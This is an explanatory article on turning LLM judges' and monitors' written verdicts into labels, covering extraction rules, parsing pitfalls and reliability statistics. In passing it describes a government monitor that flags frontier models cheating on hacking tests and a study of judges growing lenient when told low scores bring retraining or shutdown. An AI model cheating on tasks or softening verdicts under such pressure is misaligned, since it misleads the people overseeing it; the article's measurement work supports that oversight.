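# Turning the written verdicts of AI judges into reliable labels

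## Why a written judgement has to become a label

Researchers and companies often use one language model, called a *judge*, to assess the output of another. Chatbots and coding agents answer in free text, which fixed rules can rarely check, and human reviewers are slow and expensive. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, count each pairing of a model with a prompt as a separate judge, since the prompt holds the criteria. They tested 37 general-purpose models with five types of prompt, on tasks such as spotting harmful advice or deciding whether two short statements mean the same thing.

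A *monitor* is a judge that reads a model's reasoning or actions to flag a specified behaviour. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses one to look for cheating, which means breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. For AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the monitor read the full record of each model's reasoning and actions during tests of hacking skill, and labelled both whole runs and single actions. AISI published the percentage of each model's runs that included an attempt to cheat.

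That percentage comes from counting labels, but a judge often writes sentences, some of them hedged. There is more than one way to turn a sentence into a label.

### Why let a judge write at all

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A verdict written after a page of checking can therefore depend on that checking. If the verdict comes first, any explanation that follows only justifies a verdict already given.

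How much written reasoning helps a judge depends on the task. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same small open models as judges with their reasoning mode on and off, on three benchmarks where the judge picks the better of two answers. The gains were largest relative to the extra computation in maths and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, reasoning added little and sometimes made the judge worse, and it always took more computation. In the individual cases they examined, reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something step by step and hurt when it brought in irrelevant considerations. Biskupski and Kleber found a milder benefit. Their basic prompt did slightly worse on average when it asked for the verdict first, mostly with smaller models. On accuracy alone, then, there is a good case for having judges write out their reasoning on proofs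 and code, but a rather weak one for much else.

Prose also lets people check the judge, which may be the better argument for it. Biskupski and Kleber inspected the explanations of three judges and rated up to 98% of those from the two stronger models as high quality. The few poor ones came from a judge that had understood the task differently from the human annotator, which a bare "harmful" or "not harmful" would not have shown. The third and smallest model did worse (80% to 86%), and its explanations often did not match its own verdicts.

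*RealMath-Eval* (2026), a test of how well judges mark human mathematical work, describes two cases in which the judge identifies the student's key error but still gives too high a score. Anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that the judge had missed the error. Drawing on the written judgements, the paper suggests that the judge was finding errors well enough but misjudging how many marks to deduct for them.

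### Why the prose is not enough

Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, give a simple example of the problem, in which a model is asked to classify a complaint about slow restaurant service as positive, negative or neutral. The model replies with a full sentence saying that the text is negative. The reply is correct, but it still has to be reduced to the single word "negative", a process they call label mapping. This is usually easy, because a simple rule can find the label word, but it is harder when the model expresses its conclusion in other words. That probably happens more often with judges than with sentiment classifiers, since much of what judges write weighs merits against faults.

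A *label* is the category that finally goes on record for an item and that counts and decisions then use. Several uses demand one.

The most familiar use of these labels is to calculate a pass rate. Microsoft's Azure documentation describes one grader that sorts text into categories the user lists in advance. The user marks some of those categories as passing, and the grader outputs a pass or a fail.

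Researchers also need labels to rank models. To find out which of two models is better, they show a judge pairs of answers and count wins. The prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) requires a short explanation and then one letter in square brackets: A, B, or C for a tie. A prompt in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) presents four answers side by side and requires one winner, so a judge that finds two of them equally good cannot record that.

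A monitor that checks a model's actions as it works must either trigger an intervention or let each action through, however many qualifications its written judgement contains. Even when the monitor runs afterwards, as AISI's did, any mistakes in its labels affect the published figures. AISI revised its monitor several times to cut false alarms and tested it on cheating that people had already identified by hand. Because the monitor may still miss cases, AISI presents its percentages as lower bounds.

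Reinforcement learning needs a number because the model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards the answers that scored higher. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used judges to give that reward, as a whole number from 0 to 9, for tasks with no checkable answer. They trained their reasoning judges in two stages. After the first, 5% to 10% of outputs were malformed, for instance because the judge repeated itself or never stopped. The second stage reduced this to under 1%, and they found that most of its benefit came from the better formatting.

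### From item to statistic

The whole chain looks like this:

item → rationale → stated verdict → extraction step → label → statistic

AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, provides a complete example of how a written judgement becomes a label. According to AISI's *Model Grading*, the judge by default receives a question, a model's answer and a grading criterion, which together make up the item. The judge first explains its assessment in free text, called the *rationale*. It then ends with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. That line is the *stated verdict*, the conclusion the judge itself writes. The extraction step then converts the judge's output into a label using a procedure called the *extraction rule*, which here is a text search for the last grade in the output. Inspect counts each C as 1 and each I as 0, and the average is the model's accuracy.

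Real outputs often lack either a rationale or a verdict. A judge told to answer in one word gives no rationale, and a judge that rambles may never reach its verdict line. When both are present they can disagree, and whoever designs the extraction rule has to choose which one counts as the judgement. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, uses the verdict. Its rule never infers a verdict from free text, and a rationale cannot overturn a verdict that precedes it. This is a reasonable choice, but it means that the explanation has no effect on the count.

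The routes from text to label fall into five families:

- A pattern search looks for set words or phrases, as in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, whose rule tries six kinds of pattern in turn, from a verdict in a box down to the last "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text.
- A fixed output format asks the judge for text that a program can parse directly, or technically prevents it from writing anything else.
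- Token probabilities show how likely the judge was to write each possible label, and *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes how developers turn those for "yes" and "no" into a score between 0 and 1.
- Embedding models (which measure how close two texts are in meaning), entailment models (which estimate whether one text follows from another) and classifiers trained on labelled examples can all match a rationale to a category.
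- A *reader model* is a second language model that reads the judge's output and assigns the label, much as a second model in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reads test answers under instructions to extract the "final committed answer" and "NOT invent content".

### One hedged rationale, several labels

Suppose a model has solved a maths problem, and the record allows two labels, "pass" and "fail". The judge forgets its verdict line and writes only this (the example is invented):

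> Mostly correct, though the final step is unsupported; I would not call this a pass.

A keyword search that treats "correct" as a pass and "incorrect" as a fail finds "correct" and records a pass. The rule in *SLMJury* would also record a pass. None of its first five patterns fits the sentence, so it would use the sixth, which the study rates as low in confidence. A search for the word "pass" records a pass too, although the word appears in a clause saying that the answer does not pass. A search for "GRADE:" finds nothing, so the verdict is an *unreadable output*, meaning one that the extraction rule cannot label.

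If we force the judge or a reader model to answer yes or no, the answer depends on the wording of the question. "Is the solution correct?" could well get a yes, while "Does the solution pass?" should get a no. Neither answer exactly misrepresents the rationale, but each reflects only half of it.

Most human readers would probably record a fail, because the last clause more or less says so. But their choice depends heavily on their *codebook*, the written definitions and decision rules for the categories. If it includes a "partly correct" category, many would choose that. And if it defines a pass as a right final answer, a careful reader can't tell whether to record a pass or a fail, because the judge never mentions whether the final answer is right.

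Such sentences matter if they are common. Suppose a judge assesses 100 solutions and writes 60 clear passes, 30 clear fails and 10 rationales like the one above.

| What happens to the ten hedged rationales | Pass rate or average score |
|---|---|
| Keyword search records a pass | 70% |
| Researchers drop them as unreadable | 66.7% (60 of 90) |
| Human reader records "partly correct", worth half a point | 65% |
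| Human reader records a fail | 60% |

The top and bottom rows differ by ten points, enough to reorder many leaderboards, even though the judge's words are the same. Gaps in practice can be far larger. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran three extraction rules over one frozen set of answers to maths problems and got scores ranging from 54.59% to 90.37%.

### Three errors that look the same in the total

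The judge objected to the solution above, but the keyword search missed the objection and recorded a "pass". A mathematician who checks the solution, finds that it should fail, and sees that record would naturally but unfairly conclude that the judge is poor.

Sometimes the judge is wrong about the item. It may, for example, have overlooked good support for the final step. Fixing that takes a better model or a better prompt, because more careful extraction can't correct a wrong verdict. The best judge that Biskupski and Kleber tested didn't fully match the human labels. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.96, where 1 is perfect. A single annotator wrote those labels, so some of the disagreements may be the annotator's mistakes.

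An extraction rule can also misread a correct verdict. In the same tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes left out a closing bracket or put a stray space inside the verdict word. A person could still read the verdict, but a strict parser would reject it. Biskupski and Kleber loosened their parser because they did not want to lose a leading model over small formatting errors. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), which tests knowledge of Taiwan, reports the share of answers it could parse next to each accuracy figure. Inspect handles format errors according to which model made them. Under AISI's *Scoring Policy*, an answer in the wrong format from the model under test counts as incorrect, while an unreadable verdict from the judge excludes the item from the accuracy figure.

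Sometimes the judge's verdict is clear and the extraction rule works, but none of the allowed categories matches the verdict. Biskupski and Kleber's prompts allowed "similar" and "not_similar" as verdicts on a pair of statements, yet several models answered "somewhat_similar". A parser could convert that answer to one of the two allowed labels, but the label would then misstate the judge's verdict. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) describes a more general problem. Some rating tasks are loose enough that both "yes" and "no" are reasonable answers, and a rater who must choose one conveys less than a rater who may select every reasonable option. The remedy is to change the codebook, or at least to add a category.

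Comparing final labels with the truth does not separate these errors, which can even cancel out. For example, a judge may wrongly fail a sound solution but use the word "correct" in its explanation. The keyword search then records a pass, and the label is right by accident. High label accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the extraction rule works. The direct test is to compare each label with what the judge wrote, ignoring whether the judge was right about the item. Two or more coders, human or automatic, independently label the same judge outputs using one codebook. This produces a *double-coded sample*, and an agreement score measures how much the coders agree beyond what chance would give.

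## How content analysis measures the reliability of coding

Social scientists were turning prose into labels long before language models existed. In *content analysis*, coders sort newspaper articles, speeches or broadcasts into categories, and researchers count the items in each category. Much of the field's methodology is for checking whether the coders can be trusted. An extraction rule does a coder's job on a judge's output, so most of those methods apply to it too.

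### Units, categories and coders

Before coding starts, researchers choose the unit, which is the piece of text that receives one label. For a judge that grades maths solutions, the obvious unit is one complete output. The choice is harder for a monitor. If it reviews a run of ten actions and flags one as cheating, the cheating rate is 100% when the unit is the run and 10% when it is the action. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) also requires units to be independent, and ten actions from one run probably aren't.

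The next step is to write a codebook. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a reliability guide for users of a text-coding program, asks for written definitions and examples that coders can consult as they work. The categories should be exclusive, so that no text fits two, and exhaustive, so that every text fits one. "Pass" and "fail" are exclusive, but they are not exhaustive if a judge writes only "mostly correct", so the codebook also needs an "unclear" category. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, warn against counting every unclear text as a "no" instead, because this can raise agreement between coders while making the labels less valid.

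Their own experiment shows how much the codebook matters. They took text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies and had three PhD students and 13 language models label the same 100 texts per study with identical codebooks. On one task, about the domestic politics of an adversary, the students' agreement on Krippendorff's alpha was only about 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The researchers then rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and advice on mixed cases, and the students' alpha rose to 0.64. Most of the recent language models improved too, but two small older ones got worse, perhaps because they couldn't handle the longer instructions.

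Coders can practise before they start, but Krippendorff wants teams to document the training well enough for others to repeat it. Coders then work alone, using only the same written instructions. Hiring close acquaintances or people with a stake in the result, or letting coders settle doubtful cases by consensus, raises agreement without improving the labels. Similar mistakes are easy to make when testing an extraction rule. A coder who can see the rule's label will tend to agree with it. The person who wrote a pattern search is a poor choice of coder for its test, because they know exactly which phrases it matches.

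### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

"Reliability" covers three different properties in this literature, and an extraction rule can be perfect on one while failing another.

*Stability* means that a coder labels the same texts the same way on a second pass. Researchers test the stability of the extraction step by storing the judge's outputs, running the rule on them twice and comparing the labels. A pattern search always passes because the same text always produces the same match, but a reader model may label the same text differently on the second run.

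Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, measured a broader kind of stability by rerunning the judge. They ran three open models three times each, with the same prompts and settings, and used alpha to calculate the agreement among each model's runs. On one benchmark, the models judged whether a summary was factually consistent with its source article. On the other, they picked the better of two chatbot conversations or declared a tie.

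| Judge | Alpha between runs, summaries | Alpha between runs, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of the conversation pairs. These models are now old, and newer ones can be much more consistent. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 model configurations on synthetic interviews in which refugees describe their needs. The better models chose the same category for a transcript in all seven runs, although Mistral Large 3 gave a third of the transcripts two or three different categories.

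Stability is easy to force, which limits its value. Language models normally pick each token with some randomness, and switching that off makes the output repeat. When Haldar and Hockenmaier did this on the summaries, accuracy against human labels fell slightly for all three judges. Leaving the randomness on and taking a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy, from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen3.

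*Reproducibility* (Krippendorff also writes "replicability") means that different coders, working separately from the same instructions, assign the same labels. The extraction step can be tested this way by giving another team the stored outputs and the codebook and checking whether its labels match. Krippendorff considers reproducibility stronger evidence than stability. He treats it as the measure of choice because there is rarely a trusted standard to check labels against.

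However, Nakamura and colleagues point out that while anyone can replicate a keyword count, it usually misses the concept that the researchers had in mind. Two laboratories that both search for "correct" would agree perfectly on the hedged rationale from the previous section, and both would miss its objection. Reproducibility is informative only if the second coder reads the text differently from the first, which in practice means using a person or at least a different kind of rule.

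*Accuracy* means agreement with a trusted standard. For the extraction step, the standard is the label that the judge's text expresses. Marston and colleagues demonstrate a good way to build one. Two experienced coders independently labelled all 150 transcripts using a shared codebook, and a lead researcher settled the disagreements after reading both coders' reasons. The coders disagreed on only 5.3% of the transcripts, with an alpha of 0.94, so the standard depended little on the lead researcher's own opinions.

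High agreement does not by itself show that the labels are right. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, a survey of agreement measures for computational linguists, call reliability a prerequisite for validity, since coders who disagree can't all be right, though those who agree may be making the same mistakes. This is a greater concern for two reader models built on similar training data than for two people.

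### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Suppose a parser and a human coder each label 100 rationales (the numbers are invented):

| | Human: pass | Human: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser: pass | 85 | 7 | 92 |
| Parser: fail | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of rationales on which the two labels match:

Aₒ = (85 + 5) / 100 = 0.90

*Content Analysis in Mass Communication* (Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken, 2002), a survey of 200 content analyses, calls percent agreement an overly liberal index. Coders can agree by luck, and they do so more often when one label dominates. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's example, two raters label items at random, each choosing the first of two labels 95% of the time. They will agree on 90.5% of items (0.95² + 0.05²).

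Cohen's kappa subtracts that luck. It estimates chance agreement, Aₑ, from how often each coder uses each label, and then asks what share of the remaining room for agreement the coders filled:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

The parser says "pass" on 92% of rationales and the human on 88%, so chance alone would give both a pass on 0.92 × 0.88 = 0.8096 of them, and both a fail on 0.08 × 0.12 = 0.0096. Together Aₑ = 0.8192, and

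κ = (0.90 − 0.8192) / (1 − 0.8192) = 0.447

Krippendorff's alpha counts disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement within units and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance would produce. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines both as averages of a squared distance δ² between labels. For labels with no order (nominal data), δ² is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they differ. Ten of the 100 rationales have mismatched labels, so Dₒ = 0.10. For Dₑ, put all 200 labels into one pool, which holds 180 passes and 20 fails. Two labels drawn from the pool at random will differ with probability

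Dₑ = 2 × 180 × 20 / (200 × 199) = 0.181

This gives α = 1 − 0.10 / 0.181, or 0.447 again. The two scores are nearly identical here, and both are about half what most readers would expect from "90% agreement".

Kappa and alpha diverge when one coder favours a label more than the other does. If all ten disagreements were rationales that only the parser passed, kappa would rise to 0.459. With a five-five split, it would be 0.444. Alpha would be 0.447 either way. Kappa is therefore slightly higher for a parser whose errors all point the same way, and Hayes and Krippendorff count this among their reasons to prefer alpha. The effect is small in this example, but it favours the wrong parser for anyone reporting a pass rate, because one-sided errors shift the rate while evenly split errors cancel out. The seven-three split in this example puts the parser's pass rate at 92%, compared with the human's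 88%. Neither kappa nor alpha shows that gap, so it needs reporting separately.

Alpha also works with any number of coders, whereas kappa takes two, and it can be calculated when some labels are missing. However, when an extraction rule assigns the labels, treating unreadable outputs as missing removes the rule's failures from the score.

When labels have an order, alpha can also take into account how far apart two of them are. For ordinal data, the squared distance between categories c and k is

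δ² = (n_c + … + n_k − (n_c + n_k) / 2)²

where each n is the number of times the coders used a category, and the sum runs over every category from c to k. Take a pool of 40 "fail", 40 "partly correct" and 120 "pass" labels. Between "fail" and "partly correct", δ² is (80 − 40)² = 1,600. Between "fail" and "pass" it is (200 − 80)² = 14,400, so that mix-up weighs nine times as much.

The choice of distance can change alpha substantially. Hayes and Krippendorff had five people rate 40 newspaper articles on how they portrayed an election challenger, from sure loser (0) to likely winner (3). The ordinal alpha was 0.76, but treating the same ratings as unordered categories gave 0.48, because most disagreements were one step apart and the nominal distance counts small disagreements as much as large ones. Researchers should base the distance on what the labels mean, and choose it before they see alpha.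 An ordinal distance is hard to justify for a scale that includes "refused" or "unreadable", since neither has a place in the order.

### When one label is rare

In *High Agreement but Low Kappa* (1990), Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti called the gap between 90% agreement and a kappa of 0.45 a paradox. It arises whenever one label is much more common than the other, which is normal for monitors because they will label most cases as having nothing wrong.

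In real data, Nakamura and colleagues found that coders can agree often on a rare category and still have a low alpha. In four of their 14 tasks, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. Raw agreement among the three students exceeded 85% in all four, yet alpha was below 0.45. When the students looked for texts on fiscal policy, they agreed 88.0% of the time and alpha was 0.73. When they looked for claims of Western dysfunction, a rare category, they agreed 88.7% of the time but alpha was 0.39.

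Critics consider this a fault in the scores. Suppose the worked example had the same ten disagreements, split seven to three, but half of the human's labels were fails, so that both coders said "pass" on 47 rationales and "fail" on 43. Agreement would still be 90%, but kappa and alpha would jump to 0.80. The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient, AC1, that avoids this jump by estimating chance agreement differently. With two labels, its chance term is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of passes. In the original example, π is 0.90, the chance term is 0.18, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88. Marston and colleagues mention the case for using AC1 when categories are lopsided, although they use alpha themselves.

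But the parser in the balanced sample is much better, misreading only 7 of 50 fails, compared with 7 of 12 (58%) in the original sample. A parser with the original error rates would agree with the human only 69% of the time on a balanced sample, with a kappa of about 0.38. The low score in the worked example is therefore mostly deserved, since that parser misreads most of the fails and looks accurate only because the sample has so many easy passes.

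A useless rule shows what is at stake in the choice of coefficient. Imagine one that prints "pass" for every rationale without looking at it:

| Measure | Parser in the example | Rule that always prints "pass" |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Kappa | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Alpha | 0.45 | −0.06 |
| AC1 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

AC1 gives almost the same score to the parser and to a rule that ignores the text. That may be acceptable when measuring how many labels are right, but it is a serious drawback for a monitor meant to find rare cases, so kappa or alpha is the safer choice for a monitor.

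The critics are right, though, that one number leaves out too much. In a companion paper, Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended reporting agreement separately for each category. In the example, agreement is 2 × 85 / (92 + 88) = 0.94 for passes and 2 × 5 / (8 + 12) = 0.50 for fails. These two figures describe the parser better than any of the coefficients.

Rare labels also make every score unstable. Nakamura and colleagues note that with 100 texts, changing one label can shift alpha dramatically. If the parser had read one more of the fails correctly, alpha would have been 0.52 instead of 0.45. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the example's kappa is roughly 0.12 to 0.77, which ranges from near-useless to respectable.

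### How high is high enough?

Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis* gives the thresholds that most people cite. Coding with an alpha of at least 0.80 counts as reliable, and an alpha from 0.667 up to 0.80 supports only tentative conclusions.

Marston and colleagues applied these thresholds, rounding the lower one to 0.67. Against the human standard, they classed 32 of their 46 model configurations as reliable, six as tentative and eight as unreliable. The groups did not follow the scores exactly. One tentative configuration scored 0.651, below both the study's own cut-off and the 0.664 of an unreliable configuration. Within the reliable group, most of the confidence intervals overlapped.

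They also looked at the kinds of errors behind the scores, where a threshold on alpha is least helpful. On 3.6% of codings, GPT-5.4 mini disagreed with the standard by choosing a need that appeared nowhere in the transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on 0.1%, and in nearly all its other disagreements it chose a real but secondary need. GPT-5.4 mini had the higher alpha, 0.88 against 0.84, but an aid agency might well prefer Claude Sonnet 4.5.

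Hayes and Krippendorff show why a point estimate alone isn't enough to determine whether data pass a threshold. They drew 10,000 random resamples from the newspaper ratings, recalculated alpha each time, and got a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.81 around their estimate of 0.76. From the same resamples, they estimated a 95% probability that the true alpha was below 0.80 and about a 1% probability that it was below 0.70. These probabilities are more useful to a research team deciding whether to rely on the data than the label "tentative".

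The more basic objection is that no fixed number suits every use. Artstein and Poesio tie the required level of agreement to the purposes of the study. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) examined the 0.8 cut-off for labels used as training data for machine learning, and found that the pattern of disagreement is what matters. A learning system can tolerate much random noise. Systematic disagreement is worse, and it can be present even when agreement reaches 0.8. The system then learns the coders' bias along with the real signal, and tests on labels with the same bias overstate its accuracy.

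The same holds for simple counting. In the balanced version of the worked example, alpha reaches 0.80 and the parser would qualify as reliable. But it still gives a pass rate of 54% where the human finds 50%, the same four-point error as in the original version, where alpha was 0.45. When comparing two models that are three points apart, that error matters far more than the threshold. The thresholds are still useful as a warning, because an alpha well below 0.667 on a reasonably large sample nearly always means that something in the rule or the codebook needs fixing.

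### Coding the judge's text without the item

Researchers can test the extraction step alone by giving human coders the judge's text and asking which label it expresses. The coders see neither the item nor the label that the rule assigned.

Hiding the item matters because people who can see a solution start to grade it. Suppose the solution behind the hedged rationale is flawless. A coder who has checked it may be reluctant to record "fail", even though the judge more or less wrote that. The label would then mix the judge's opinion with the coder's own.

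Researchers usually validate a judge by having people label the same items, which measures agreement with the judge rather than how reliably its written verdicts are coded. *Tiny Moves* (Dobrowolska, Hintzen and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to check whether an AI system had repaired errors planted in descriptions of biochemical pathways. Two biologists labelled 20 of the same cases using the judge's exact prompt, without seeing the judge's labels or each other's. One matched the judge on all 20 cases, and the other disagreed with it on one, giving an alpha of 0.90.

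On a harder task, rebuilding pathways from partial clues, the biologists had an alpha of 0.93 with each other on whether the right input molecules were present, but only 0.41 and 0.49 with the judge. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and found that the judge and the biologists differed in scientific strictness. For example, when the reference named a whole protein family, the judge rejected a specific member of that family and the biologists accepted it. If the biologists had read only the judge's explanations, they would presumably have recorded its rejections as rejections, and agreement would have been far higher.

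A test of the extraction step could run as follows:

1. Store the judge's complete outputs and draw a random sample of them.
2. Remove the item and the extracted label, but keep the whole rationale and any verdict line, so that coders can notice when the two conflict.
3. Write a codebook that defines each label by what the judge's text must express, and include a category for texts that express none. It also has to say whether the verdict line or the rationale wins when they disagree.
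4. Have at least two people code the sample independently, and calculate the agreement between them.
5. Settle their disagreements, then compare the result with the rule's labels, category by category.

The fourth step comes before the fifth because it helps explain a low score for the rule. If two careful readers can't agree on what the judge meant, the texts or the codebook are ambiguous, and that ambiguity accounts for part of the low score. Nakamura and colleagues found that language models also disagreed with one another far more on texts that had divided their human coders. The remedy for such ambiguity is a clearer codebook, or a judge prompt that asks for a plainer conclusion.

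Some rationales will not make sense on their own. If a judge compares two answers and writes "the second one is safer", coders need to know that the second answer was B. The codebook can give them this information without showing them the answers.

Rare labels are a bigger difficulty. A random sample of 100 outputs may contain only a dozen fails, too few to measure precisely how well the rule finds them. Researchers can sample extra outputs that the rule labelled "fail", but coders must also read many that it labelled "pass". In the worked example, the errors that matter most are the seven misread fails, which are all among the 92 outputs that the parser labelled "pass". If the researchers sample the two groups at different rates, they must weight the results by the size of each group before calculating an overall error rate.

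## Searching the text for a verdict

Pattern search is the extraction rule that takes the least compute, and it needs no second model. A programmer describes what a verdict looks like, usually as a *regular expression* (a compact notation for text patterns), and a program scans the judge's output for matches.

When the output contains an agreed verdict line, other methods are unlikely to be much more accurate than searching for it. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, asked 68 models whether pieces of code contained a security hole, and told them to open each reply with "Verdict: vulnerable" or "Verdict: not vulnerable". They labelled the replies once by searching for that line and again by giving the full text to three reader models. Where the line was present, two of the reader models agreed with it on 99.9% of replies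 from the median tested model, and the third on 96.8%. The final scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by a median of 0.001. Most problems with pattern searches come from outputs where the line is missing, malformed or inconsistent with the rest of the text.

### Six patterns in order

To cope with such outputs, programmers often write a *cascade*, a list of patterns that the program tries in order until one matches. *SLMJury* used one to read 16 small judges, which had to decide whether another model's answer was correct:

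1. Boxed: CORRECT or INCORRECT inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that models often use for final answers.
2. Bold: either word in bold type.
3. Labelled: a phrase such as "verdict: ..." or "my judgement: ...".
4. Opening word: the reply, or its first line, starts with "correct" or "incorrect".
5. Sentence: a template such as "the solution is ..." or "therefore, ...".
6. Last mention: whichever of the two words comes last in the text.

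*SLMJury* rates the boxed and bold patterns as high-confidence, the last mention as low and the others as medium. If a pattern matches more than once, the last match counts, because judges usually give their verdict at the end. If nothing matches, the label is "Undefined".

The same cascade handled outputs from two prompts. Judges allowed 8,192 tokens mostly ended with the box they had been told to write. Judges limited to 10 tokens could write little more than one word, so most of their labels came from the opening-word pattern and the two below it. The cascade found a label in at least 94% of every judge's outputs, and in over 99% for most judges. These high rates are weak evidence that the labels are right, because a cascade that ends with "last mention" will label nearly any text containing the word "correct", whatever the text means.

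*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) went further and gave every output a label. It tested whether judges become more lenient when told that low scores will get a model retrained or shut down. Each judge had to write a verdict line (SAFE or UNSAFE), a score from 1 to 5 and a one-sentence reason. The program looked for either word on the verdict line, then for variants such as "not safe" or "deemed safe". If it found neither, it used the score, treating 1 and 2 as unsafe and 4 and 5 as safe. Anything still unresolved, including a score of 3, went to GPT-4o-mini, which had to choose one of the two labels.

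Two of these steps look fragile. As described, the first would label "Verdict: not safe" as SAFE, because it contains "safe" but not "unsafe", and the program would stop before checking for "not safe". The score step treats low scores as unsafe, but the judge's instructions don't define the scale, and a judge might use 5 for "very harmful". Both problems are probably rare, but the leniency that Gupta and colleagues measured averages only about 2 to 3.5 percentage points per judge, so even a few misread verdicts would matter if they were more common under one prompt than another.

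They report a label for all 18,240 judgements. This is hard to reconcile with their detailed results, where some rows for one judge cover only 9 to 13 of 80 responses.

*PRIMEAPE* instead rejects doubtful outputs. Its parser accepts "Response A" for "A" and reads "A/B/Tie: B" as B, but it rejects conflicting verdicts, an unfilled "A/B/Tie", and any output longer than 10,000 characters. Rejection seems the better default for research because rejected outputs show up in the totals, where researchers can decide how to count them, while a wrong guess looks like any other label.

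### First match or last?

Taking the last match works only if the judge puts its conclusion last. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026), language models rated how winning or losing money would feel, from −50 to +50. A program recorded the last number in each reply, which works for a reply like "I would say 25". But Grok 4.3 sometimes gave its rating first and then explained it, so the program recorded the last number in the explanation, such as a sum of money or an endpoint of the scale. It recorded the wrong number for 25 of 2,400 ratings this way, in some cases with the wrong sign.

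The same study took the first number in the output when it tested a base model, which has had no training as a chatbot and only continues a text. The prompt ended where the rating belonged, so the first number was nearly always the rating.

The choice between first and last should therefore depend on where the prompt asks for the verdict. It also needs checking for every new judge, because the same last-number rule failed on only one of the nine chat models in that study. Looking for the verdict after a marker such as "Verdict:" makes position matter less, although the judge may still write the marker twice.

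### Strict or tolerant?

A strict parser accepts only the exact format the prompt requested, while a tolerant one accepts anything close enough to be clear. In *TRACE*, Sun, Shi and He (2026) compared the two on the same saved runs, in which agents searched advertising data for the cause of a change in a campaign's performance. The final answer had to name the cause (and sometimes the affected part of the campaign), list evidence and add an explanation. The strict parser required the whole structure, while the tolerant one required only a readable decision.

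| Model | Strict parser | Tolerant parser |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.140 | 0.159 |
| Same model after reinforcement learning | 0.317 | 0.434 |
| Same model after training on worked examples | 0.637 | 0.637 |
| Same model after worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 0.757 | 0.757 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.665 | 0.686 |

The choice of parser made no difference for the models trained on worked examples, because they had learned the format. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score by 0.177 under the strict parser and by 0.275 under the tolerant one, so someone comparing training methods could reach quite different conclusions about how well it works, depending on the parser.

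Sun and colleagues used the tolerant parser for their main results, which is sensible when the question is whether the agent found the cause. A missing explanation did not count against the agent, but if the agent garbled the affected part of the campaign, the parser treated that part as absent, and an answer that needed it could not get full credit. Being strict about the fields that decide the score and lenient about the rest is a good rule for parsing judges' verdicts too.

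Strict parsing does less harm when nearly all outputs follow the format, but exceptions tend to cluster in particular models. Cichoń and Dmitruk found three output formats that broke their search for the verdict line. Using a tolerant search or a reader model instead changed the score by 0.03 to 0.10 for the affected models, compared with a median change of 0.001.

Loosening the pattern is sometimes the wrong response to a failed match. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), which measures how often judges change their verdicts when rerun, reports that parsing failed on about 24% of one judge's outputs and on almost none of the other's. The cause was a bug in text generation, though it looked as if a wordy judge was ignoring its instructions. A more tolerant parser might have labelled enough of the damaged outputs to hide the bug.

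### When one label contains another

A careless search for "CORRECT" will also match "INCORRECT". Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) made and documented this mistake in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*. They were studying whether small models abandon correct answers when a user objects, and a judge sorted the answers into CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED and UNCLEAR. Their first run produced 190 CORRECT labels, 10 RETRACTED, and no INCORRECT or UNCLEAR.

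According to those counts, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters had answered every trivia question correctly on the first attempt. The researchers knew this could not be true because they had read wrong answers in the transcripts. Their program searched each verdict for "CORRECT" before "INCORRECT", and since "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", it recorded every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT. They fixed this by matching only whole words and testing for "INCORRECT" first.

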